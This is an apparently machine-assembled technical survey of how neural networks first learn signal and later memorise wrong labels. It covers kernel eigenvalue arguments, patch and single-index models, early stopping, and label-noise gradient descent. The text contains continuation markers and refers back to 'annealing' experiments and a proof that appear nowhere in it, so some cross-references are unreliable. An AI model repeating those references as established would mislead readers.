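Neural networks can memorise labels that have no connection to the inputs. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label. A small version of the Inception convolutional network fitted all 50,000 labels, with the same training settings as for true labels. Its test accuracy was 9.8%, about chance for ten classes, compared with 85.8% after training on the true labels. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels. A network's size therefore can't explain why it generalises, because the same network can also memorise random labels.

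In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomised 20% to 80% of the training labels for fully connected networks on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on held-out images peaked while training accuracy was still low, then fell as the networks fitted the random labels. Arpit and colleagues also counted the held-out images close enough to a decision boundary that a change to the pixels too small to notice could alter the prediction. This count rose sharply during memorisation, which suggests that fitting random labels requires a more complicated boundary.

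Early in training, networks can ignore most wrong labels. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, networks after five epochs predicted the true label for 96% of the mislabelled training examples when 20% of the labels were wrong, and for 83% when 80% were wrong.

The features could change in all of these experiments. But a network with a fixed kernel learns in the same order, and in that case simple algebra explains why.

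### Fast and slow components of the labels

Take squared error, a constant kernel and a network whose output starts at zero. As in the solution by Jacot and colleagues, the error splits into components along the eigenvectors of $K$, the kernel matrix divided by the number of examples. Each gradient step multiplies the component with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, so the fraction left after $k$ steps is

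$$(1-\eta\lambda)^k \approx e^{-\lambda\tau}, \qquad \tau=\eta k$$

where the approximation holds for small steps. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer follows this formula closely if the layer is wide enough and the learning rate and initial weights are small.

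Suppose the training set has ten photographs of cats, nine labeled $+1$ for "cat" and one wrongly labeled $-1$. The kernel value is 1.09 between a photograph and itself and 0.99 between any two different photographs. $K$ then has one eigenvalue of 1, whose eigenvector weights all ten photographs equally, and nine eigenvalues of 0.01, whose eigenvectors describe differences between photographs.

The average label is 0.8, and the network learns this average quickly. It then has to raise nine outputs from 0.8 to 1 and lower the tenth from 0.8 to $-1$. These changes take much longer because they depend on the small eigenvalues.

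| Effective training time | Progress on the average | Progress on the differences | Output, correct label | Output, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 4.9% | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 100% | 39.3% | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 100% | 63.2% | 0.93 | −0.34 |
| 500 | 100% | 99.3% | 1.00 | −0.99 |

At time 5, the network classifies all ten photographs as cats, including the mislabelled one. Its output on that photograph changes sign at about time 59, and by time 500 it has memorised the wrong label.

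Early in training, correcting the network's output on one photograph shifts its outputs on the others by nearly as much, so nine upward corrections outweigh one downward correction. The wrong label still has some effect, since it lowers the average label from 1 to 0.8.

Memorising the wrong label does not necessarily harm predictions on new inputs. If a new photograph has a kernel value of 0.99 with each of the ten training photographs, the network's output on it reaches 0.79 by time 5 and stays there. The output moves towards the wrong answer only for photographs that resemble the mislabelled one more than they resemble the others. Whether stopping early helps therefore depends on the kernel, and *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* describes the cases.

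### A stopping step needs a learning rate

In the cat example, 50 steps at $\eta=0.1$ fit 99.5% of the average and 4.9% of the differences. Halving the rate and doubling the number of steps keeps the effective training time the same and gives 99.4% and 4.9%. *Analytic expressions for the output evolution of a deep neural network* (Borovykh, 2019) gives the same kind of solution for deep networks in the kernel regime.

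The right step at which to stop training therefore depends on the learning rate. The output on the mislabelled photograph changes sign at about step 590 if $\eta=0.1$, but at about step 5,900 if $\eta=0.01$. Stopping after 1,000 steps would prevent memorisation at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

The equivalence fails for large steps. At $\eta=1.99$, just below the example's critical rate of 2, each step multiplies the error in the average by $-0.99$ and the error in the differences by 0.98, so the network learns the average more slowly than the differences.

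With small steps and a fixed kernel, a higher learning rate should lead to earlier memorisation, which is the opposite of the result in *Joint Optimization Framework*. SGD noise may explain the difference, and Borovykh's analysis suggests how it could contribute even in the kernel regime. Noise of equal strength in all directions prevents the network from fully fitting its labels, although it does not make the learned function smoother.

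### Where wrong labels lie in real data

The cat example works because the photographs are far more alike than different. Arora and colleagues tested whether real images have a similar structure, using two classes from MNIST and two from CIFAR. The kernel's eigenvalues fell off quickly, so only a few were large. The true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Random labels were spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors, so nearly all of a random labelling lay along those with small eigenvalues. This explains why random labels take longer to fit, as Zhang and colleagues had observed.

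In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) measured how few directions a network learns quickly. For a network with about 270,000 weights and 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cars, they computed the singular values of the matrix of gradient features. The squares of these values are proportional to the kernel's eigenvalues. Only 10 to 20 singular values were more than a tenth of the largest, so nearly all the eigenvalues were at most a hundredth of the largest eigenvalue. A random labelling has about 0.2% of its squared length along 20 directions out of 10,000.

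*Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) reports the same order of learning in a large random-feature model, whose features stay fixed during training.

Wrong labels can also follow a pattern. In *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared two kinds of error on CIFAR-100, each affecting 40% of the labels. Symmetric noise changes a label to any other class at random, while pair noise changes labels from a given class to the same wrong class each time. Their DenseNet memorised wrong labels earlier under pair noise than under symmetric noise.

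The majority-vote picture may explain why. If the network first learns the average label of each class, its score for the true class is about 0.6 under both symmetric and pair noise. Symmetric noise divides the other 0.4 among 99 classes, so each gets about 0.004. Pair noise gives all 0.4 to a single wrong class, so a much smaller adjustment can change the prediction. Song and colleagues also found that the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled images overlapped heavily at 50% training accuracy, both for pair noise and for a set of food photographs with naturally occurring label errors. In such cases, a low loss is poor evidence that a label is correct.

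### A guarantee for clustered data

Li and colleagues (not the group that ran the annealing experiments) proved a theorem that formalizes the majority vote. Their inputs are vectors of length 1 that form $K$ clusters of similar size, and each input is within $\varepsilon_0$ of its cluster's centre. All inputs in a cluster have the same true class, but a class can contain several clusters, so a straight boundary may not be able to separate the classes.

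Each class corresponds to a number between $-1$ and 1, and $\delta$ is the smallest gap between two of these numbers. In each cluster, up to a fraction $\rho$ of the labels may be wrong, in any pattern.

The network has one hidden layer of smooth units, and gradient descent on squared error trains only the first layer. Li and colleagues proved that if the clusters are tight enough, the hidden layer is wide enough and $\rho\le\delta/8$, then with high probability gradient descent reaches a point at which the network predicts the true class for every input within $\varepsilon_0$ of a cluster centre, including the mislabelled training examples. The required width and number of steps depend on how many clusters there are and how distinct their centres are, but not on the number of training examples.

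The limit on $\rho$ is easiest to understand when all inputs in a cluster are identical. Labels differ by at most 2, so the wrong ones shift a cluster's average label by at most $2\rho$. The proof allows for twice this error, $4\rho$, which must be at most half the gap between classes. For two classes at $\pm1$, the theorem therefore covers up to 25% wrong labels in each cluster, whereas a majority vote would work with almost 50%. For ten evenly spaced classes, the limit drops below 3% because a single output number represents all ten.

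When correctly and wrongly labelled examples have identical inputs, the network gives them the same output, so it never memorises the errors and there is no need to stop training early. If the inputs differ even slightly, a wide enough network can eventually fit every label.

The condition applies to each cluster separately. If most labels in one cluster were wrong, the majority vote there would give the wrong class, even if errors were rare across the dataset.

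### Memorisation takes the weights farther

The weights also have to move farther to fit a slow component. To change the outputs by a given amount along an eigenvector, they have to move a distance proportional to $1/\sqrt\lambda$. In the cat example, they move 0.8 to fit the average and 6 in a perpendicular direction to fit the differences. Their distance from the start is 0.85 at time 5 and 6.05 at the end of training. If all ten labels were correct, the final distance would be 1.

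Arora and colleagues used this distance to bound the test error. On MNIST and CIFAR, both the bound and the measured error rose with the share of random labels.

Li and colleagues proved a lower limit on the distance that does not require a fixed kernel. If two inputs lie within $\varepsilon_0$ of each other and their labels differ by $\delta$, a randomly initialised network must move its weights by at least about $\delta/\varepsilon_0$ to fit both, because it has to turn a small difference in input into a large difference in output. With $n$ examples in $K$ clusters, the minimum distance grows as

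$$\sqrt{\frac{\rho n}{K}}\;\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon_0}$$

Quadrupling the number of wrong labels doubles the lower bound on how far the weights must move from their initial values to fit those labels. This bound assumes small initial weights and no more wrong labels per cluster than input dimensions. At the early-stopping point, the distance from the initial weights has an upper bound that does not depend on the number of wrong labels. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that penalising this distance could also protect against memorisation.

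### The MNIST experiment

To test these ideas, Li and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on 50,000 MNIST digits, some of which had labels chosen uniformly at random. After 200 epochs, the network fitted the corrupted labels almost perfectly, and its test accuracy was poor.

With early stopping, test accuracy stayed high. Even when half the labels were random, the network predicted the true label for nearly 100% of the training digits. About 45% of the labels in that run were wrong, since a random label is right one time in ten. In a separate experiment with 3,000 digits, the weights moved farther from their starting point when more labels were random.

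The losses on clean and corrupted examples were less clearly separated for photographs. With 30% of CIFAR-10 labels randomised, an early-stopped ResNet mostly had higher losses on the corrupted examples. At 50%, the two sets of losses overlapped more.

These results agree with the theorem, but they do not show that a fixed kernel was responsible. The MNIST network was deeper than the theorem allows, used an adaptive optimiser and may have changed its features substantially. A simulation closer to the theory used 400 inputs in two artificial clusters, with about 15% of them mislabelled, and a network with 1,000 hidden units. The losses on correct and wrong labels were clearly separate at step 80 but overlapped by step 4,500, when the network had memorised the wrong ones.

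### What changes when the features move

The fixed-kernel account is most reliable early in training. Borovykh notes that the linear approximation can fail after many steps, especially in narrow networks. Memorisation happens late and moves the weights farther from their initial values, so a finite network may leave the kernel regime before it has fitted the wrong labels. In that case, the formula can explain why the network learned the signal first but may not predict when or how it memorises the wrong labels.

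Once the kernel changes, the network no longer learns along each eigenvector at a fixed speed. Feature learning can make the signal easier to fit, but it can also adapt the kernel to wrong labels. Göring and colleagues found that the kernel of a convolutional network changed about as much on shuffled labels as on true ones. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) still finds two stages in a network whose features change, and memorisation gradually becomes dominant on the mislabelled examples.

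The distance the weights move from their starting point also becomes harder to interpret. In Pellegrini and Biroli's model, strong feature learning made the weights grow about a hundredfold even though every label was correct, so a large distance is not in itself a sign of memorisation.

Networks can even fit wrong labels first. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* found, with four optimisers, that networks fitted wrong answers to arithmetic problems slightly before correct ones, and that the gap was larger when fewer answers were wrong. For arithmetic, this does not contradict the fixed-kernel account, because the initial kernel is poorly suited to modular addition and the correct answers may have no advantage along its top eigenvectors. The same order on MNIST is harder to explain, since Arora and colleagues found that true digit labels do align with the top eigenvectors,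 at least for two classes.

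## How does a feature-learning network go from learning signal to memorising noise?

With a fixed kernel, a network fits wrong labels late because those labels lie mostly along components with small eigenvalues. Once the features change, no fixed set of eigenvalues determines the order of learning, so explaining that order requires tracking the weights. Two analyses from 2025 do this for networks with one hidden layer. In both, the network learns the signal first and memorises noise later, but they differ on what memorisation does to the features already learned.

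### Signal patches and noise patches

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Andi Han, Wei Huang and colleagues) uses a data model common in the theory of feature learning. Each input consists of two patches, like two pieces of an image. One patch is $y\mu$, where $y=\pm1$ is the true label and $\mu$ is a fixed signal vector. The other is $\xi$, a Gaussian random vector that is independent of the label and has $d$ coordinates, each with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each training label is wrong with probability $p<\frac12$.

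The network has $m$ ReLU units for the class $+1$ and $m$ for $-1$. Each unit applies the same weights $w$ to both patches and adds the results, as a convolutional network would. The output $f$ is the average activity of the first group minus that of the second. Training uses the logistic loss and changes only the weights $w$.

Every gradient step adds multiples of the training patches to the weights. For a unit that votes for class $j$, the weights at any time are therefore

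$$w = w_0 + j\,s\,\frac{\mu}{\|\mu\|^2}+\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{\xi_i}{\|\xi_i\|^2}$$

The signal coefficient $s$ measures how much of the signal the unit has learned, and the noise coefficient $r_i$ measures how much of the noise patch in example $i$ it has memorised. The noise patches are random high-dimensional vectors, so they are almost perpendicular to each other, and $r_i$ has little effect on the output for any example other than $i$.

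### Why the signal grows first

Let $\tilde y_i$ be the given label of example $i$, right or wrong, and let $g_i = 1/(1+e^{\tilde y_i f(x_i)})$ be the pull of that example on the weights. As in the annealing proof, it falls from about 1/2 towards zero as the network fits the label. One step of gradient descent changes the coefficients by

$$\Delta s = \frac{\eta\|\mu\|^2}{nm}\Big(\sum_{\text{correct}}g_i-\sum_{\text{wrong}}g_i\Big),\qquad \Delta r_i = \frac{\eta\|\xi_i\|^2}{nm}\,g_i$$

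The sums cover about half of the examples, those whose signal patch activates the unit. The noise coefficient $r_i$ grows only in units that push the output toward the label of example $i$ and respond to its noise patch.

All examples share the signal, so their contributions to the growth of $s$ add up, except that wrongly labelled examples subtract from the total. Each noise coefficient grows only from its own example. In the synthetic experiment of Han and colleagues, there are 100 examples with 2,000-dimensional patches, $\sigma=1$, $\|\mu\|=20$ and 10% wrong labels. The squared length of a noise patch is about 2,000, five times the signal's 400. But a unit responds to the signal in about 50 examples, 45 with correct labels and 5 with wrong ones. The net contribution to $s$ is therefore proportional to $(45-5)\times400=16{,}000$, compared with 2,000 for a single noise coefficient, so $s$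 initially grows eight times as fast.

About half the units respond to any given noise patch, so averaging over all units doubles the advantage to a factor of 16. In general this factor is $(1-2p)\,n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$, where $\mathrm{SNR}=\|\mu\|/(\sigma\sqrt d)$ is the signal-to-noise ratio.

### How the wrong labels catch up

Let $S$ and $R_i$ be the averages of $s$ and $r_i$ over the units that count towards the relevant class. On a correctly labelled example, the output in the direction of the given label is approximately $S+R_i$, because the signal and noise patches both increase it. On a mislabelled example it is approximately $R_i-S$, so the network fits the wrong label only once the memorised noise $R_i$ exceeds the signal $S$.

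If the units' on-off states stay fixed and the noise patches are exactly perpendicular, the updates for the synthetic dataset give the values below. One unit of time is $2nm/(\eta\sigma^2d)$ steps, or $m$ steps at the experiment's learning rate of 0.1.

| Time | Signal $S$ | Noise $R$, correct label | Noise $R$, wrong label | Output towards a correct label | Output towards a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
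| 1 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.1 | −1.2 |
| 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 | −0.4 |
| 3.5 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| 7 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.9 |

The signal grows mostly before time 1 and then slows sharply. At the start, the 90 correctly labelled examples have a total pull of 45 and the 10 wrongly labelled ones have 5. By time 1, the network already fits the correct labels well, so their total pull has dropped to about 9.8. The wrong labels now produce confident mistakes, so their total pull has risen to 7.6. The two pulls nearly cancel, so $S$ almost stops growing.

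Nothing cancels the pull of a mislabelled example on its own noise coefficient. At time 1, that coefficient grows seven times as fast as the coefficient of a correctly labelled example, and it overtakes the signal at about time 3.5. The better the network predicts the true labels, the harder the mislabelled examples pull on their noise coefficients, so learning the signal leads to the memorisation that follows.

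### The two-stage theorem

Han and colleagues proved that training goes through these two stages. At the end of the first, after a number of steps

$$T_1 \propto \frac{nm}{\eta\,\sigma^2 d}$$

the signal coefficients exceed all the noise coefficients. The network classifies every correctly labelled training example correctly and predicts the true class for every mislabelled one. If training stops there, the test error is at most $e^{-d/(Cn)}$ for some constant $C$, which is tiny when $d$ is much larger than $n$. If training continues until the loss is close to zero, the network fits the wrong labels of a constant fraction of the training set.

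The theorem requires $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ to stay of constant order as the dataset and dimension grow. Han and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Kou and colleagues (2023), in which $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ goes to zero. Noise learning then dominates from the start, and the network never goes through a stage of ignoring the wrong labels.

The theorem also requires a small learning rate, at most of order $n/(\sigma^2d)$. Under this condition only the effective training time $\eta T_1$ matters, so the theorem does not show whether a large step or SGD noise would delay memorisation.

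### A test error that depends on reused noise

Han and colleagues proved that the test error at the end of training is at least $p/2$, or 5% if 10% of the labels are wrong. (If the two classes have different flip rates, $p$ is the smaller one.) The bound relies on an unusual test set, in which each input contains the noise patch of a randomly chosen training example, plus fresh noise. They justify this as a model of spurious features, such as backgrounds that appear in both training and test images.

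The figure of $p/2$ arises because a fraction $p$ of test inputs reuse the noise patch of a mislabelled training example. If the network has memorised that patch, it predicts that example's wrong label, which differs from the test input's true class half the time.

The argument fails when the noise is entirely fresh. In 2,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random vectors is typically about 0.02, so a new noise patch barely activates what the network has memorised. The output towards the true class stays close to $S$, which in the table is positive and still rising at time 7. In this model, memorisation adds a harmful component to the weights without removing the signal.

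### The experiments

In the synthetic run, Han and colleagues trained the network for 200 steps. Accuracy on the mislabelled examples, measured against their wrong labels, dropped to zero and then climbed. The largest noise coefficients of these examples also overtook the largest signal coefficient. In a second run without wrong labels, the signal stayed ahead throughout.

The run was outside the theorem's conditions. For 100 examples, the theorem requires well over 10,000 dimensions, but the run used 2,000, and its learning rate was at least twice the permitted maximum. The two stages therefore seem to occur under a wider range of conditions than the proof covers.

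Han and colleagues also trained a VGG network with SGD on CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cars, with 20% of the labels flipped. Accuracy on the wrong labels again fell before rising to 100%, and test accuracy remained below that of a network trained on correct labels. They then applied SHAP, which estimates how much each pixel contributes to a prediction, to mislabelled images. At epochs 1 and 41, the network relied on recognisable parts such as wings and the outlines of cars. At epochs 81 and 121, the important pixels were scattered and often in the background. These are a few selected images, so they illustrate the theory more than they test it.

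The first stage also shows in the training accuracy, which levels off near the share of correct labels. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, accuracy on the given labels after five epochs was 79% when 20% of the labels were wrong and 20% when 80% were wrong.

### Selecting examples by their loss

The first stage can be used to find wrong labels. Small-loss selection treats examples with a low loss as correctly labelled and discards or down-weights the rest. Han and colleagues proved that at $T_1$ a loss threshold of $\log2\approx0.69$ perfectly separates correctly labelled examples from wrongly labelled ones. This is the logistic loss when the network's output is zero, so the rule keeps the examples on which the network's prediction matches the given label.

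The rule works only if practitioners apply it at the right time. In the worked example, the losses at time 1 are about 0.12 for correct labels and 1.44 for wrong ones. At time 7 they are 0.04 and 0.34, both below the threshold, so the rule would keep every wrong label. Practitioners cannot compute $T_1$ for real data, and Han and colleagues suggest using the peak in validation accuracy instead.

Perfect separation also depends on the assumption that wrong labels are random. The separation was less clear in Song and colleagues' experiments when the errors followed a pattern, and Han and colleagues say their theory does not cover label errors that depend on the input.

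### Three time scales in a wide network

The patch model hands the network a signal that a single direction in the weights can capture completely. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, studied a task in which the network has to find a hidden direction and then apply a nonlinear function to it. The inputs are Gaussian vectors $x$ of dimension $d$, and the labels are

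$$y = \varphi(u\cdot x)+\varepsilon$$

where $u$ is the hidden direction, $\varphi$ a nonlinear function and $\varepsilon$ random noise that stays fixed for each example. This is a single-index model. The labels are real numbers, so label noise here means a random error in every label instead of a few flipped ones.

The network averages $m$ hidden units, $f(x)=\frac1m\sum_i a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x)$, and each $w_i$ always has length 1. All the output weights $a_i$ start at the same value and stay approximately equal, so a single number $a$ describes them. The alignment $v$ is the component of the $w_i$ along $u$. Training is gradient flow on squared error, and the number of examples $n$ grows with the network to keep $\alpha=n/(md)$ fixed. Time means effective training time, with a learning rate proportional to the width, as in mean-field scaling.

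If $a$ starts at about 1, training passes through three periods:

| Time | Output weights and alignment | Training and test error |
|---|---|---|
| about 1 | both change substantially, and the units turn towards $u$ | both fall together |
| between 1 and $m$ | $a$ grows slowly | training error falls slowly, test error stays roughly constant |
| about $m$ and beyond | $a$ grows to about $\sqrt m$, $v$ falls to about $1/\sqrt m$ | training error goes to zero, test error rises |

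In the simplest case, the network's activation function matches $\varphi$. Both $a$ and $v$ then approach 1 in the first period, and the test error falls to the lowest value that the label noise allows.

The network cannot fit the noise at that point because its output weights are too small. A classical bound by Bartlett puts a limit proportional to $a\sqrt{d/n}$ on how well such a network can match random labels. Since $n/d=\alpha m$, fitting noise of standard deviation $\varepsilon_0$ requires $a$ to be at least about $\varepsilon_0\sqrt{\alpha m}$, apart from a constant that depends on the activation function. For $\varepsilon_0=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.3$, this minimum is about 1.6 for a network with 100 units and about 16 for one with 10,000.

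The network therefore cannot memorise the noise until $a$ has grown. Montanari and Urbani found that $a$ changes so slowly that everything else settles as if $a$ were constant. At any moment, the training and test errors are close to those of a network whose output weights are fixed at the current value. They also found that, when the labels are pure noise, a network whose output weights are fixed below a threshold proportional to $\sqrt m$ never reaches zero training error. This suggests that limiting the output weights could prevent full memorisation, however long training lasts.

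### Feature unlearning

Montanari and Urbani call the late fall in alignment "feature unlearning". One can split the activation function into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-order parts. When averaged over the units, the part of order $k$ is multiplied by $a v^k$ in the output. In the numerical solutions, the product $av$ stays close to 1 while $a$ grows and $v$ shrinks.

For example, suppose $a=50$ and $v=0.02$. The linear part still has its full strength, $50\times0.02=1$, but the cubic part has strength $50\times0.02^3=0.0004$. The network has kept almost nothing of what it learned except the linear part. Its units now point mostly in other directions, which fit the noise in individual labels.

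The test error therefore rises to that of a kernel method. Ba and colleagues found, in a similar setting, that fixed kernels cannot beat the best linear function when the number of examples is proportional to the dimension. In one of Montanari and Urbani's examples, the target has a linear part with variance 0.9 and a cubic part with variance 0.17, and the label noise has variance 0.09. They define the error as half the mean squared error, so the lowest possible test error is 0.045. Their formula for the matching kernel-regime network gives a final error between 0.128 and 0.150, about three times as high. Most of the increase comes from losing the cubic part, and the rest from fitting noise.

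In terms of the feature-learning strength $\gamma$, output weights of about 1 correspond to mean-field scaling and output weights of about $\sqrt m$ to NTK scaling. Long training on noisy labels thus moves the network from mean-field scaling towards NTK scaling. Kumar and colleagues explain grokking by the opposite change, in which a network leaves the kernel regime late in training.

A network whose output weights start at about $\sqrt m$ skips the useful period. It learns the best linear function by a time of about $1/m$. Its units then move substantially, but perpendicular to $u$, so the test error does not improve. If the initial output weights are above the threshold for interpolation, the network fits all the noise by a time of about 1. In this model, starting in the kernel regime therefore leads to worse features and earlier memorisation.

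The results of Han and colleagues and of Montanari and Urbani have more in common than they first appear to. In the single-index model, $av$ is the size of the signal component after accounting for the output weights, and it survives memorisation just as $S$ does in the patch model. The patch model needs only a linear signal, so it still predicts well on fresh inputs. When the task also needs a nonlinear function of the hidden direction, the same change in the weights makes predictions on fresh inputs substantially worse.

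### Larger networks overfit later if the data grow too

Montanari and Urbani conclude that larger networks start to overfit later, since features appear at a time of about 1 and overfitting at a time of about $m$, the number of units. But they hold $n/(md)$ constant, so doubling the number of units also doubles the number of examples $n$ when the dimension $d$ is fixed. The delay could come from the extra units or the extra data.

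Another calculation in the same paper helps to separate them. It keeps $n/d$ fixed while the width grows, with pure noise as labels and the output weights held at 1. For one choice of activation function and noise of variance 1, the network can fit the noise if $n/d$ is below about 1.18. The time this takes is proportional to the width in the calculation's own units, where the learning rate does not increase with width. In mean-field units, the time does not grow with width. In this case, widening the network without adding data therefore gives no extra protection against fitting noise.

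The patch model leads to the same conclusion. Increasing the width $m$ slows the growth of signal and noise coefficients equally. Adding examples slows only the noise coefficients, because each example contributes a smaller share of the average loss, while the examples' contributions to the signal still add up. With four times as much data, the network learns the signal in about the same number of steps but takes roughly four times as many to memorise the wrong labels.

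### Which parts have a proof

Montanari and Urbani's account is rigorous only for the early part of training. They proved that the output weights grow at most linearly in time and that the gap between training and test error is at most of order $(1+t)^2/\sqrt m$, so the gap is small for times much shorter than $m^{1/4}$. They also proved that the network follows the simple equations for $a$ and $v$ up to a time of order $(\log m)^{1/3}$. Ignoring constants, these two times are about 10 and 2 for $m=10{,}000$, whereas overfitting should begin at a time of order 10,000.

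The rest relies on dynamical mean-field theory, a technique from statistical physics that reduces the training of a very large system to equations for a few average quantities. To make these equations manageable, Montanari and Urbani replaced the network's errors on the training examples, as functions of the weights, with Gaussian random functions that have the same means and correlations. The equations are exact for this substitute but only approximate for the real network.

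The time scale $m$ comes from an extrapolation. For large but finite $m$, the corrections to $a$ and $v$ are of size $t/m$, which suggests that the early description fails when $t$ is about $m$. Numerical solutions are consistent with this, but Montanari and Urbani write that the solutions cover too few widths to settle the exact scaling of the late period. Simulations of networks trained with SGD on 200-dimensional inputs matched the predicted curves well.

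### Unlearning without memorisation

Feature unlearning can also occur when there is nothing to memorise. Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, analysed nearly the same network and task, but with a fresh batch of examples at every SGD step. At infinite width, two equations describe training, one for the alignment $v$ and one for the output weight $a$. The alignment changes quickly until the pair reaches a certain curve, and then both drift slowly along it. The direction of the drift determines whether the network keeps or loses its features.

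It can lose them when the activation function has a low-order nonlinear part that the target lacks or has with the opposite sign. Suppose both have the same linear and cubic parts, but the activation's quadratic part is $+1$ and the target's is $-2$. An aligned network then adds a quadratic term of the wrong sign. It can shrink this term without losing the linear one by lowering $v$ and raising $a$. On the slow curve for this example, the loss is 7.33 at $v=0.1$ and $a\approx3.7$, and 7.18 at $v=0.05$ and $a\approx12.8$. It approaches 7, the loss of a network that learns only the linear part.

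The test loss keeps falling in this case, unlike in Montanari and Urbani's model. The network still ends up with the same loss as in the kernel regime, so a falling test loss does not guarantee that it is keeping its features. In this example the alignment eventually shrinks slowly, as $t^{-1/3}$, so halving it requires training for eight times as long.

Imai and colleagues proved that unlearning occurs under these conditions for a certain range of initial output weights, and found that networks starting from other values could avoid it. The proof assumes the two time scales separate cleanly, which the researchers checked numerically. In simulations of real networks with 500 and 1,000 units, the alignment declined and the output weights grew over 10,000 steps, as predicted.

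The set-up makes unlearning more likely than it might be in practice. All the output weights start at the same positive value, so the network cannot use units of opposite sign to cancel the unwanted quadratic term. Montanari and Urbani also start all the output weights at the same value. *Theory of learning of high-dimensional controlled non-linear dynamical systems (I)* (2026) predicts similar unlearning in models that evolve over time under learned controls, but does not demonstrate it.

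### Features that survive memorisation

Some networks memorise wrong labels but keep the features they have learned. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* tested this on addition modulo 113. In the known solution to this task, each hidden unit's weights vary periodically with the input number, at one main frequency. After training, the experimenters split each unit's weights into the strongest frequency and the remainder, much as the patch model splits weights into signal and noise.

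Even when 80% of the training labels were wrong, the network reached nearly perfect test accuracy if only its strongest frequencies were kept, although the full network's answers were badly corrupted. The rest of the network could still reproduce many of the wrong labels but contributed little to correct answers. The network had therefore learned the rule, but the memorised part was masking it. This fits the patch model, in which signal and memorised noise add together, better than it fits feature unlearning.

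In *Reason to Rote* (2025), models trained on ordinary addition with some wrong answers gave the correct answer to almost all the mislabelled training problems by step 4,000, without needing such a repair. They later memorised the wrong answers, but their accuracy on new problems stayed nearly perfect.

### When to stop

Both theories support stopping early, as the fixed-kernel analysis does, but they differ on how precise the timing has to be. In the patch model, the interval between learning the signal and memorising the wrong labels depends on $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$. On the synthetic dataset, the network has learned most of the signal by time 1, and the memorised wrong labels outweigh it from time 3.5, so training for four times as long as needed would spoil the result on inputs that share noise with the training set.

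In Montanari and Urbani's model, the best time to stop training is the end of the first period, but stopping later raises the test error only slightly as long as the training time is well below $m$. For a network with 10,000 units and a proportionately large dataset, the stopping time could be wrong by a factor of 100 with little effect on the test error. The safe interval is this long because the dataset is large relative to the input dimension. With a small dataset, a wide network may have no such interval, and validation error remains the practical guide to when to stop.

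## Can flipping labels at random during training help a network learn the signal?

Networks eventually memorise wrong labels that stay fixed during training. Label-noise gradient descent instead starts from correct labels and flips each one with probability $p$ at every step, independently of earlier steps. If $p=0.1$, an example has its correct label in about 900 of 1,000 steps, so the network has no consistent wrong label to memorise.

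Fresh flips also limit how closely the network can fit the true labels. Let $z$ be the output in the direction of the true label. With the logistic loss, the true label pushes $z$ up with strength $1/(1+e^z)$, and a flipped label pushes it down with strength $1/(1+e^{-z})$. On average the two balance at

$$z=\log\frac{1-p}{p}$$

which is 2.2 for $p=0.1$. At this point, flipped labels push nine times as hard as true ones but a ninth as often. The loss cannot reach zero, and the weights never stop moving.

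### Why random pushes shrink weights

HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Shape Matters*, explain the effect of this movement with a single weight that changes at random by a fixed percentage:

$$v' = v\,(1\pm\eta)$$

Both signs are equally likely. At $\eta=0.1$, one step up and one step down multiply the weight by $1.1\times0.9=0.99$. After 1,000 steps, the weight in a typical run is about 0.7% of its initial value. The average over all runs stays at the initial value because a few rare runs end with enormous weights. The logarithm of a typical weight falls by about $\eta^2/2$ per step. Halving the learning rate therefore cuts the shrinkage per step to about a quarter, and in gradient flow the shrinkage vanishes.

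HaoChen and colleagues applied this idea to the model $f(x)=\sum_k v_k^2x_k$, in which only a few inputs matter. At every step they randomly added $+\delta$ or $-\delta$ to the label, the numerical equivalent of flipping it. Without this noise, large initial weights keep the model in the kernel regime, where it fits the data but generalises poorly. The noise first shrinks all the weights. After the learning rate drops, the gradient restores the weights on the inputs that matter, while the noise keeps shrinking the others.

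They proved that this recovers the true solution from arbitrarily large initial weights if the noise is strong enough. The shrinkage per step, of order $\eta^2\delta^2$, has to outweigh the gradient's effect, of order $\eta$. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) studies a similar model with $d$ inputs, of which $\kappa$ matter. Label noise reduces the number of examples needed from order $d$ to order $\kappa\ln d$. For $d=1000$ and $\kappa=10$, that is about 70 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. With a small learning rate, the process takes about $\eta^{-2}$ steps.

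Adding Gaussian noise of constant size to the weights does not have this effect, because the noise does not weaken as a weight shrinks. When HaoChen and colleagues trained a VGG19 network on CIFAR-100 with large batches, label noise improved the validation error by around 15% and Gaussian noise improved it by around 2%.

### When the signal is weak

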